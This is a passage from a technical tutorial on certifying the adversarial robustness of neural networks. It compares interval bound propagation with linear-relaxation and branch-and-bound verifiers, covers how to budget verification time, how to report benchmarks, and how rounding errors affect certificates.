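Unlike images, text sometimes has few enough possible perturbations to check them all. For the short sentence "you 've seen them a million times .", Huang and colleagues count 2,951 versions with up to three typing errors, if each error hits a neighbouring key. Running the network on every version gives an exact answer, so it is a complete verifier. This takes about 1,500 times as long as IBP's two forward passes, but a few thousand passes through a small network are still quick, so enumerating a set of substitutions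 this small is a better use of time than computing any bound.

They used such exhaustive searches to test networks trained on adversarial examples and found that these networks were weak. Their IBP-trained networks were almost as accurate on unchanged text and had much higher verified accuracy. This agrees with the image results, but they used shallow networks to make training for verification easier.

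### Products and softmax in attention

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, rely on attention. For each pair of words, an attention layer multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products to get a score. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the words' values. Both factors in each of attention's products depend on the text and so have ranges, whereas each product in an affine layer has one fixed factor.

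IBP bounds such a product by multiplying the end points in all four combinations and keeping the smallest and largest result. Suppose the factors have positive centres a and b and radii r and s. Their product can then exceed ab by

as + br + rs.

If both radii double, the last term quadruples, so wide ranges grow faster in attention than in affine layers, where doubling the input radius doubles the output radius.

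The softmax adds a dependency loss because IBP bounds each weight separately, without the constraint that the weights sum to 1. For two words with scores between −1 and 1, IBP's range for each weight, 0.12 to 0.88, is exact. But if both words have the value 1, the weighted average is always 1, while IBP gives a range from 0.24 to 1.76.

Linear relaxation can keep some of these dependencies. Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN bounds a product with two planes above it and two below, and any weighted average of the two upper planes is also a valid upper bound. For example, x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.25 when x is between 0 and 1. IBP treats the factors as independent and gives an upper bound of 1. The upper planes here are x and 1 − x. Each reaches 1, but their average is 0.5 everywhere, so the bound falls to 0.5.

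The only IBP result for a full-size transformer is a failure. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) lists IBP's certified accuracy on BERT, a widely used language model, as "N.A." because the bounds grow exponentially with depth until they are useless. This is a reason not to rely on IBP for such models, but it doesn't measure how many more texts a tighter bound would certify on the same network. The vision-transformer proofs in the 2026 verification competition don't measure the benefit of tighter bounds either, because they have no IBP figure for comparison.

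### Cutting the input box into pieces

Cutting the input box into small enough pieces brings IBP as close to the exact answer as the user wants, which splitting on ReLUs does not do. IBP's lower bound on a margin is below the true minimum by at most the width of IBP's output range, and that width shrinks towards zero as the pieces shrink.

For a linear network, the remaining error is easy to calculate. Let R be the true radius of the margin over the whole box, and cut every side into k equal parts. IBP's lowest bound over all the pieces is then too low by

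(R/k)(1/τ − 1).

Doubling k halves the error. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the true minimum margin is 0.1R. The error must be less than 0.1R, so k must be greater than 90. With 91 parts per side, the number of pieces is 91^d for d inputs:

| Inputs | Pieces |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91 |
| 2 | 8,281 |
| 3 | 753,571 |
| 4 | about 69 million |

For a small colour image, cutting each side just once would give 2^3072 pieces, or about 10^925.

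A verifier rarely needs the full grid, because branch-and-bound halves only the pieces it has not yet proved, so small pieces occur only where the margin is low. Li and colleagues note that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The simplest rule for splitting a piece is to halve its longest side. It often works better to halve the side with the largest product of |a_i| and length, where the a_i are the coefficients of the linear lower bound.

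Li and colleagues have those coefficients because they combine splitting with linear relaxation. This combination usually needs far fewer pieces than splitting with IBP, whose dependency loss remains even in pieces without unstable ReLUs.

IBP and linear relaxation differ clearly on control problems. To prove that a controller brings a system to rest, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, and prove that V falls at every step. Suppose one step moves the state from x to x/2, and V(x) = x². The verifier must then prove that x²/4 − x² is negative. For x between a and b, where a > 0, IBP bounds the two terms separately and gets an upper bound of b²/4 − a², which is negative only if b < 2a. This fails on any piece that includes zero, so in practice the proof leaves out a small region around the target. IBP needs eight pieces to cover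 the range from 0.01 to 2. Linear relaxation, with a straight line above x²/4 and a tangent below x², needs three. If each of four inputs had to be split into that many pieces, IBP would have 4,096 pieces to bound and linear relaxation would have 81.

IBP with splitting can still be faster when a few cuts are enough. By the earlier estimate, CROWN takes about as long as one forward pass per neuron. For a network with three layers of 64 neurons, that is 192 passes, in which time IBP can bound 96 pieces. This allows nine parts per side with two inputs, three with four inputs and two with six. With seven inputs, halving every side already gives 128 pieces. Splitting with IBP therefore makes sense if there are at most a handful of inputs and τ is already fairly high. Otherwise it is better to try a tighter bound on the whole box first, then split with that bound if it fails. These counts are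 only rough because they ignore how well each method runs in parallel.

### Decoders for wireless images

Le and colleagues compared IBP with two linear relaxations on a network used for source-channel coding rather than classification. In this setup, one network turns an image into radio symbols and another, the decoder, reconstructs the image from the received symbols. The verifier must prove that the average pixel error stays below a threshold for all noise within a given range. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information.

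The decoders take between 32 and 256 complex numbers as input, equivalent to 64 to 512 real numbers, which is too many to split the input box along every dimension. None was trained on IBP bounds. Some were trained with a penalty on their Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the output can move for a given change in the input. On the largest decoder, the penalty reduced an upper estimate of this constant from 215.6 to 25.5.

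The main comparison used ten images, five noise levels and seven error thresholds, or 350 cases. The receiver's estimate of the signal's phase could be wrong by up to 10 degrees. This error rotates all the symbols by the same angle, and Le and colleagues described it to the verifier in two ways. These are the cases certified for the largest decoder with the penalty:

| Description of the phase error | IBP | DeepPoly | α-CROWN |
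|---|---|---|---|
| A separate range for each symbol | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| One rotation shared by all symbols | 0 | 192 | 192 |

DeepPoly took about 0.10 seconds per query and α-CROWN about 0.11, because α-CROWN starts with a pass equivalent to DeepPoly and stops once it has a proof. This first pass was enough for every case that either method proved, so optimising the slopes proved no further cases. IBP certified no cases under any form of training, and it could have saved at most about a tenth of a second per query.

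Describing the input with two shared numbers, instead of a separate range for each symbol, produced ten times as many certificates. Separate ranges let each symbol rotate by its own angle, which can't happen on the real channel. The shared description adds a layer that computes all the rotated symbols from these numbers, and linear relaxation keeps track of that connection. IBP can't benefit in the same way, because after the added layer it again stores a separate range for each symbol.

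Le and colleagues also sent images over a real radio link, under milder conditions. For each of ten images, the largest error in 30 transmissions was between 38% and 65% of the DeepPoly bound. If the link stayed within the verified range, the bounds were at most about 2.6 times the true worst-case error, and they might be much closer, since ordinary transmissions are unlikely to hit the worst case.

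These results match those for image classifiers trained without IBP bounds. They can't show whether IBP would be enough for a decoder trained on its own IBP bounds.

### Networks without negative weights

If a network has no negative weights and every activation function is non-decreasing, raising an input never lowers an output. Such a monotone network reaches its lowest output at the corner of the input box where every input is lowest, and its highest at the opposite corner. IBP computes exactly these two values, because each lower bound depends only on the lower bounds in the previous layer, and each upper bound only on the upper bounds.

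These bounds are exact at any depth and any perturbation radius, even with unstable ReLUs. Every path through the network is positive, so the network automatically meets the sign condition for exact bounds. If an output should fall as some input rises, the designer can feed in the negative of that input.

A classifier's margin is the difference between two scores, and the difference of two monotone functions need not be monotone. IBP would be exact for each monotone score but could still be loose for the margin. Monotone networks are therefore most useful where the property concerns a single output, such as a predicted water level that must stay below a limit.

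### Differences of two monotone networks

Few functions are monotone, but Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build more general ones by subtracting one monotone network from another:

f(x) = p(x) − q(x).

Taking absolute values in the forward pass keeps the weights of p and q non-negative. A third of the neurons in each hidden layer use the ReLU, a third use −ReLU(−x), and the rest use tanh. The activations are mixed because ReLUs alone, with non-negative weights, can only produce convex functions.

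Over a box with lowest corner u and highest corner v, the output lies between p(u) − q(v) and p(v) − q(u). IBP gives the same range. It computes the separate ranges of p and q exactly, so any looseness comes from the final subtraction.

How much the subtraction loses depends on the choice of p and q. The paper's example is f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. With p = x and q = 2 max(x − 1, 0), the bounds are [−2, 2]. With p = min(x, 1) and q = max(x − 1, 0), they are [−1, 1] for the same function. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the width can't be smaller than the function's total variation, the sum of its rises and falls. Here that is 1 + 1 = 2, so no other choice gives narrower bounds. The true width is 1, so τ is at most 0.5 on this interval. This limit applies only to differences of monotone networks. The sliced network for |x| described earlier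 also changes direction once, but its IBP bounds on the whole interval are exact.

Fingerhut and colleagues trained such networks to fit a wavy function of one input, without any penalty on the bounds, and compared the verifiers at a radius of 0.05. The width columns give the width of each method's range divided by the width of the true range, so 1 is exact and larger values are looser. The researchers estimated the true width by sampling. The time columns give each method's running time divided by the time for two plain forward passes.

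| Layers | IBP width | CROWN width | α-CROWN width | IBP time | CROWN time | α-CROWN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.07 | 1.001 | 10.8 | 23.5 | 1,490 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.004 | 8.1 | 54.4 | 6,130 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.002 | 9.9 | 112 | 8,750 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.002 | 10.2 | 193 | 12,900 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.002 | 11.2 | 256 | 20,600 |

With eight layers, IBP took 2.35 milliseconds, CROWN 54 milliseconds and α-CROWN 4.3 seconds. IBP's range was narrower than CROWN's and only 5% wider than α-CROWN's. With two layers, IBP's range was more than three times too wide. IBP gets tighter with depth here, whereas it gets looser in networks with random weights of both signs. This is probably because a shallow network has to build the waves from large rises in p and q that mostly cancel, as x and 2 max(x − 1, 0) do in the example.

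IBP should take about as long as two forward passes, and the measurements don't separate calculation time from software overhead. For these networks, a user can skip the verification library and run the network on the two corners.

Adding a small penalty on the width of the bounds during training removed nearly all of the looseness. In three-layer networks for the same function, a penalty weight of 0.01 reduced the relative width from 1.82 to 1.02 without worsening the fit. For a system of two connected water tanks, the relative width fell from 1.88 to 1.00. A penalty weight of 1 did not tighten the bounds further and made the networks fit worse. The tanks are an easy case because their next state is a monotone function of the current one. The wavy function has six turning points, but a narrow interval seldom contains one, so the function's total variation there usually equals its true width.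 Wider intervals would be harder because they would contain turning points more often.

The restriction reduces accuracy somewhat. Fingerhut and colleagues measure fit by R², the share of the variation in the data that a network explains, and find that it is at most 0.011 lower than for unrestricted networks. Because the unrestricted networks have very little error to begin with, even a small drop in R² can be a large relative increase in error. For the wavy function with four layers, R² falls from 0.9998 to 0.9895, so the unexplained share rises from 0.02% to about 1%, a factor of 50. For a pendulum, the unexplained share roughly doubles, from 0.6% to 1.2%, and for the tanks with eight layers, it hardly changes.

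Adding inputs loosened the monotone networks' bounds only slightly. With 20 inputs and a radius of 0.5, the bounds were 1.07 times the sampled width, compared with 1.77 for zonotopes on an unrestricted network. With 100 inputs, the figures were 1.17 and 360, but the comparison isn't fair because at least one of the unrestricted networks fitted the data poorly. Only two of the inputs had a nonlinear effect in this test, so it provides little evidence about functions in which many inputs interact. All the experiments are regression tasks with 32 neurons per hidden layer in each monotone network, so they don't show that the losses would be as small on image classification.

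## Deciding how much verification to pay for

A stronger verifier can add certificates only for inputs that IBP has not certified and an attack has not broken, so the number of these inputs is an upper limit on what it can add. Counting them takes little computation, so a user should do it before deciding whether to run a stronger verifier.

### From the cheapest check to the dearest

1. Run the network on every test input. No verifier can certify an input that the network misclassifies without perturbation.
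2. Attack every input with a strong version of PGD.
3. Run IBP on every input.
4. Count the inputs that the attack has not broken and IBP has not certified. If certifying all of them would not change the decision at hand, stop.
5. Run CROWN-IBP on the undecided inputs, CROWN on those that remain, and then α-CROWN.
6. Run branch-and-bound on the rest, with a time limit for each input.

A certificate counts regardless of which method found it. CROWN might fail on an input that IBP has certified, but this doesn't matter because step 5 excludes that input.

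The attack that Gowal and colleagues use takes 2,000 steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass, while IBP takes two passes in total. Anyone short of computing time can run IBP first and attack only the inputs it does not certify, which gives the same count of successful attacks. Attacking the certified inputs as well tests the software, because a successful attack on one of them means there is a fault in the verifier, the arithmetic, or the copy of the network that the verifier analysed.

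Which steps are worthwhile depends on the network. CROWN-IBP needs about one backward pass per class, or about 12 for ten classes and about 200 for TinyImageNet's 200 classes. On interval-trained networks, CROWN rarely certifies anything that IBP misses, so it makes sense to go straight from IBP to α-CROWN or branch-and-bound.

### The count for one MNIST network

Gowal and colleagues published enough figures for one MNIST network at ε = 0.1 to work through these steps. They give error rates, so the numbers of images here are arithmetic from those rates:

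| Group | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without perturbation | 106 |
| Classified correctly but broken by the attack | 105 |
| Certified by IBP | 9,708 |
| Undecided | 81 |

IBP leaves 292 images uncertified. The network misclassifies 211 of these, either unperturbed or under the PGD attack, which leaves 81 undecided. The exact solver certifies 69 of the 81. For each of the other 12, it either finds an adversarial example that PGD missed or runs out of time.

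With a limit of ten minutes per image, the solver needs at most 13.5 hours for the 81 images, plus any time for the linear program it falls back on after a timeout. Without the attack, it would have to check all 186 correctly classified images that IBP left uncertified, which could take up to 31 hours. Checking the whole test set could take up to 1,667 hours.

Dividing the maximum time by the number of new certificates gives an upper limit of about 12 minutes per new certificate here. For the CIFAR-10 networks from the same experiments, the limit is 18 minutes at 2/255 and 67 minutes at 8/255, and for MNIST at 0.4 it is six hours. The solver often finishes early, so the true times are lower, but each new certificate clearly takes longer as the solver finds fewer of them.

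A user can estimate how much the solver would raise certified accuracy by running it on a random sample of the undecided images first. The CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 has 1,079 undecided images, which could take 180 hours. A sample of 100 would take at most 17 hours, and the solver would certify about 55 of them. That result would give a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points for the gain from the full run. The actual gain was 5.9 points. The sample has to be random because the first few hundred images of a test set can be easier or harder than the rest.

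### A search with cheap verifiers and a final check with an expensive one

Kaulen and colleagues faced the same decision on a much larger scale. They wanted to compare training methods fairly, but each method has settings that trade accuracy on unperturbed images (clean accuracy) against certified accuracy. The result of comparing single networks therefore depends on the trade-offs their developers chose. To avoid this, they looked for each method's Pareto front, the networks that no other network matches or beats on both measures.

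They trained 300 networks per method for each dataset and radius, in three searches of 100. In each search, a statistical model used the results so far to predict clean and certified accuracy for untried settings, and the software then trained a network with the settings predicted to extend the front most. The settings included the learning rate, the length of the warm-up, the strength of the attack, the weight on the IBP loss, and a training radius of up to twice the test radius. To save time, they steered the search away from networks with very low clean or certified accuracy. At 2/255, for example, the minimums were 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy.

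Complete verification of every network was impractical. Verifying the MTL-IBP networks on the final front for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took an average of 47 seconds per image, or about 130 hours per network. At that rate, 300 networks would occupy one graphics processor for four and a half years. During the search, Kaulen and colleagues therefore counted an image as certified if IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN certified it, and they ran each method only on images that the faster methods had failed to certify. They then removed near-duplicates from the resulting fronts and ran α,β-CROWN on the remaining networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

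To check whether the cheap verifiers ranked the networks as α,β-CROWN did, Kaulen and colleagues used rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| SABR | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The faster verifiers are nearly as good as α,β-CROWN for choosing settings at 8/255, but they are a poor guide for MTL-IBP at 2/255. The correlations behind these findings each come from only 8 to 13 networks, all on the Pareto front for their method. The search discarded any network that did badly under CROWN but would have done well under branch-and-bound, so the correlations cannot show how often that happened.

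### Which training methods came out ahead

The next table gives both ends of each method's front on CIFAR-10 after complete verification. Each cell contains clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| ε | Training method | Network with the highest clean accuracy | Network with the highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 75.26% / 54.29% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 79.49% / 54.13% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
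| 2/255 | SABR | 83.10% / 60.03% | 79.90% / 64.49% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 81.54% / 62.82% | 79.10% / 64.61% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 62.20% / 28.33% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 61.43% / 28.72% | 49.73% / 34.78% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 59.12% / 28.68% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 58.82% / 32.55% | 51.87% / 35.74% |

At 2/255, the combined front of all four methods contains only SABR and MTL-IBP networks. SABR is better for users who want high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP is slightly better for those who want high certified accuracy. The best interval-trained network is almost 9 points behind in certified accuracy and also has lower clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the combined front also contains only SABR and MTL-IBP networks.

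At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP offer the best certified accuracy among the networks with high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP do better where certified accuracy is the priority, but the differences are small. Kaulen and colleagues trained the selected settings with three random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, so the 0.4-point gap between the highest certified accuracies of IBP and MTL-IBP does not show that either method is better.

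Part of this good result for interval training comes from careful tuning. It did best when the clean loss had more weight, and for longer, than in most earlier work. Tuning helped CROWN-IBP even more at 2/255. One of the best earlier results was 67.6% clean and 57.1% certified accuracy, and tuning raised these to 76.3% and 60.9%.

### How much a long time limit adds

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, finding good MTL-IBP settings took 237 hours, while verifying the ten selected networks with α,β-CROWN took 1,311 hours. Verifying the eleven interval-trained networks took only 226 hours, because IBP and linear bounds settle most of their images.

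Kaulen and colleagues then asked what would happen with shorter limits:

| Dataset | Training method | Time with 1,000 s per image | Shorter limit | Time with the shorter limit | Factor saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 1,311 hours | 100 s | 208 hours | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 1,585 hours | 100 s | 227 hours | 7.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 208 hours | 250 s | 119 hours | 1.7 |
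| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 888 hours | 250 s | 445 hours | 2.0 |

The paper describes the CIFAR-10 saving as more than an order of magnitude, but its examples give factors of six to seven. The limit of 100 seconds preserved the CIFAR-10 fronts according to the main text, but only recovers most of the settings on them according to the appendix. Certified accuracy itself still rises with a longer limit.

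The hours saved by a shorter timeout give a rough count of the images it affects. Stopping verification of an image at 100 seconds instead of 1,000 saves at most 900 seconds, so a saving of 1,104 hours across ten MTL-IBP networks means that at least 440 images per network ran for longer than 100 seconds. At most about 750 did, because each still takes 100 seconds of the remaining 208 hours. The extra 900 seconds per image can therefore add at most 7.5 percentage points of certified accuracy. The true gain is smaller because some of these images also time out at 1,000 seconds.

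Running fewer trials in the search also saves time, but it reduces the quality of the results more. Kaulen and colleagues measured the quality of a front by the area it covers in a plot of clean against certified accuracy. For SABR on TinyImageNet, this area grew by 9% between the 50th and the 100th trial of each search. They advise anyone with a limited budget to shorten the verifier's time limit before reducing the number of trials.

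### The case for cheap verification and the case for long limits

Kaulen and colleagues want researchers to develop networks that are quick to verify, rather than keep raising time limits to gain a few more certificates. Their main evidence is that short limits are enough to tell good settings from bad ones. They also worry that only groups with large computing clusters can do research that needs more than a thousand hours of verification per comparison.

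The argument for long time limits is that some certificates can't be obtained without them. A ranking of networks can be correct even if the verifier misses hundreds of robust images in each one, but those misses matter to someone who needs a proof for one of the images. Kaulen and colleagues say that final published results still need long limits to reach the highest certified accuracy.

Much also depends on what "cheap" means. As a check on their software, Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and verified them with CROWN alone:

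| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified by CROWN | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% |

By this measure, the interval-trained network is the best of the three. But complete verification certified 62.8% of the images for the original SABR network and 63.2% for the original MTL-IBP network, while no verifier certified more than 57.5% for the interval-trained network. Researchers who judged networks by CROWN alone would choose one that is 12 to 13 points less accurate and also less robust.

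The evidence therefore supports giving branch-and-bound a shorter time limit, but not replacing it with CROWN. α,β-CROWN is still a strong verifier when limited to a hundred seconds on a modern graphics processor. The verification times for IBP-R networks also suggest that most of the gain comes early.

### When to stop

A user choosing between networks doesn't need the exact certified accuracy of any of them. Once one network's certified accuracy exceeds another's accuracy under attack, the first is more robust on these test images, and more verification cannot change that ranking.

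In the last table, the interval-trained network's true robust accuracy lies between 53.21% and 57.50%, and the MTL-IBP network's lies between 50.09% and 68.76%. These ranges overlap, so CROWN's bounds don't show which network is more robust. Branch-and-bound would need to certify 742 of the MTL-IBP network's 1,867 undecided images to lift its certified accuracy above 57.50%. The user can then stop and leave the other 1,125 undecided. If the ranges still overlap after 100 seconds per image, it is usually better to choose by clean accuracy or verification time than to run the verifier longer. A difference of less than half a point could disappear if the networks were retrained.

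**Reporting a benchmark.** Other researchers will compare their results with the reported number, so the time limit should match the one used for the results in the comparison, often 1,000 seconds, and be the same for every network. Extending it only for a favoured method would bias the comparison. The report should also name the hardware, because a slower machine would get through fewer cases in the same time. Kaulen and colleagues, for example, gave each run an Nvidia H100 GPU and 14 CPU cores.

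**Certifying one critical input.** If a decision depends on a single input, averages are irrelevant and a long time limit is practical. A 12-hour overnight run is 43 times as long as a 1,000-second run. But each extra ReLU that the verifier has to split can double the number of cases, so in the worst case the longer run can split only about five more ReLUs. If the bounds are still far below zero after the first hour, trying a verifier with tighter bounds is better than waiting.

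The user can also try to prove robustness at a smaller radius. IBP's margin bounds never improve as ε grows, so the user can find the largest radius that IBP certifies by binary search. Ten steps take about 20 forward passes and narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000. A proof at ε = 0.07 may be enough even if the original aim was 0.1. If the input remains undecided at every useful radius, the user should treat it as unsafe.

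At run time, nobody knows the correct class of a deployed network's inputs, so the verifier has to use the predicted class. It can prove that the prediction stays the same within a radius ε of the input, but not that the prediction is correct. This is still useful against tampering. If an attacker has changed an input by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered version, so a certificate for the altered version shows that the network gives the same answer for the original.

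IBP is the natural choice for this because it is fast. As a rough indication, Gowal and colleagues trained a small network with IBP for one pass through the MNIST training set in 3.5 seconds on a single Titan Xp graphics card. That is about 0.06 milliseconds per image, though a system that handles inputs one at a time would be slower.

The system needs a fallback for predictions that IBP cannot confirm, such as asking a person or taking a cautious default action. With the MNIST network at ε = 0.1, between 186 and 292 of every 10,000 images would need the fallback, depending on how many of the 106 misclassified images have a wrong answer that IBP can prove stable. For the networks in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP certified none of the test images, so almost every input would go to the fallback. A system that will check inputs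 at run time should therefore use a network trained for IBP from the start.

### Errors to look for in a published result

The SABR figures show that nearly identical networks can have a certified accuracy of 46% with CROWN and 63% with branch-and-bound. If two rows of a table come from different verifiers, the weaker verifier's result is only a lower bound on what the stronger one would have found. Different time limits cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Kaulen and colleagues also warn that a short time limit may favour small networks in comparisons between architectures, since large networks take longer to verify.

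Suppose a verifier certifies 60 of 100 images, finds adversarial examples for 30 and runs out of time on 10. The certified accuracy is 60%. Leaving the timeouts out of the total would give 67%, and counting them as robust would give 70%. If a paper reports only the certified accuracy, the reader can't tell whether the other 40 images are vulnerable or undecided. Papers should therefore also report the number of timeouts and the attack accuracy.

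The fronts above come from settings tuned on the test images. To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search using 20% of the training images as a validation set, then evaluated the chosen networks on the test set. The networks tuned on the test set were always better at 2/255 and better most of the time at 8/255. Part of this difference may come from less training data, if the networks tuned on the validation set learned only from the other 80%. But some inflation is unavoidable when networks are chosen by their test scores. With 10,000 images, a certified accuracy of 64% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so when several hundred networks are compared, some of the best one's lead is probably luck.

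A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, which leaves vulnerable images among the undecided ones and makes a stronger verifier look more useful than it is. Gowal and colleagues report an attack error of 60.1% for their large CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with 20 PGD steps and no restarts. Their main result for this setting, with 200 steps and ten random starts, is 65.23%. If both figures describe the same network, the weak attack leaves 834 images undecided and the strong one leaves 321. At ten minutes per image, the difference is up to 85 hours of solver time. Strengthening the attack is therefore usually the best first use of extra computing time.

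Verifiers often work on an exported copy of a network, and *TorchLean* lists ways in which the copy can differ from the original, such as using a different convention for padding the edges of an image. The certificate then holds for the copy but may not hold for the network in use. A user can catch many such errors by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the scores. If the software rescales pixel values before they reach the network, it also has to rescale the radius ε by the same factor.

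### Rounding errors and checked certificates

A proof can also fail because computers round. Most networks use single-precision numbers, which have 24 binary digits, so each operation can introduce a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. At 100 million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing. As a result,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

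The order of addition affects the result, and different graphics processors and software libraries add in different orders. The same network can therefore produce slightly different scores on two machines.

A verifier can keep its bounds valid despite rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. But even a correct proof about exact arithmetic doesn't cover the deployed network's own rounding errors. *TorchLean* cites Jia and Rinard (2020), who exploited numerical errors to refute robustness claims, and Szász and colleagues (2025), who argue that such a proof does not automatically hold for the deployed network.

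A simple precaution is to require a margin bound clearly above zero. Suppose the last layer adds up 512 terms whose absolute values total 100. The rounding error of this sum is at most about 512 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 100, or 0.003. A margin bound of 0.1 is safe against that error, but one of 0.0001 isn't. Earlier layers add their own rounding errors, so 0.003 is only a minimum allowance. These errors are a good reason to store the bound with each certificate, and not just the verdict.

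*TorchLean* is a more thorough remedy. It defines the network in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and uses that same definition to run and verify the network. A fast external verifier such as α,β-CROWN can still do the search. It then outputs a certificate containing the input range of each ReLU, the linear bounds, the chosen slopes and any split decisions. Lean repeats each step and accepts the certificate only if the results agree. A bug in the external verifier can therefore cause Lean to reject a certificate, but not to accept a false one.

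Accepting only checked proofs can more than halve the number of properties a user can verify. In a test on 30 properties of fully connected MNIST networks, IBP in Lean proved none and CROWN in Lean proved 6, in about 23 seconds. An external α-CROWN run verified 13 properties in about 8 seconds, but Lean had not checked those results.

Even the checked results in this test did not rule out rounding errors, because the checks used Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers. Lean can calculate with these but cannot prove anything about them, so the user has to trust that the processor handles them correctly. *TorchLean* also includes an exact model of single-precision arithmetic, for which it proves that the computed ranges contain the true values. But in one experiment with a neural controller, a step that took Python 0.015 seconds took about 1,212 seconds with the exact model. That delay may be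 acceptable for one critical input to a small network, but not for a benchmark of 10,000 images or for checks at run time.
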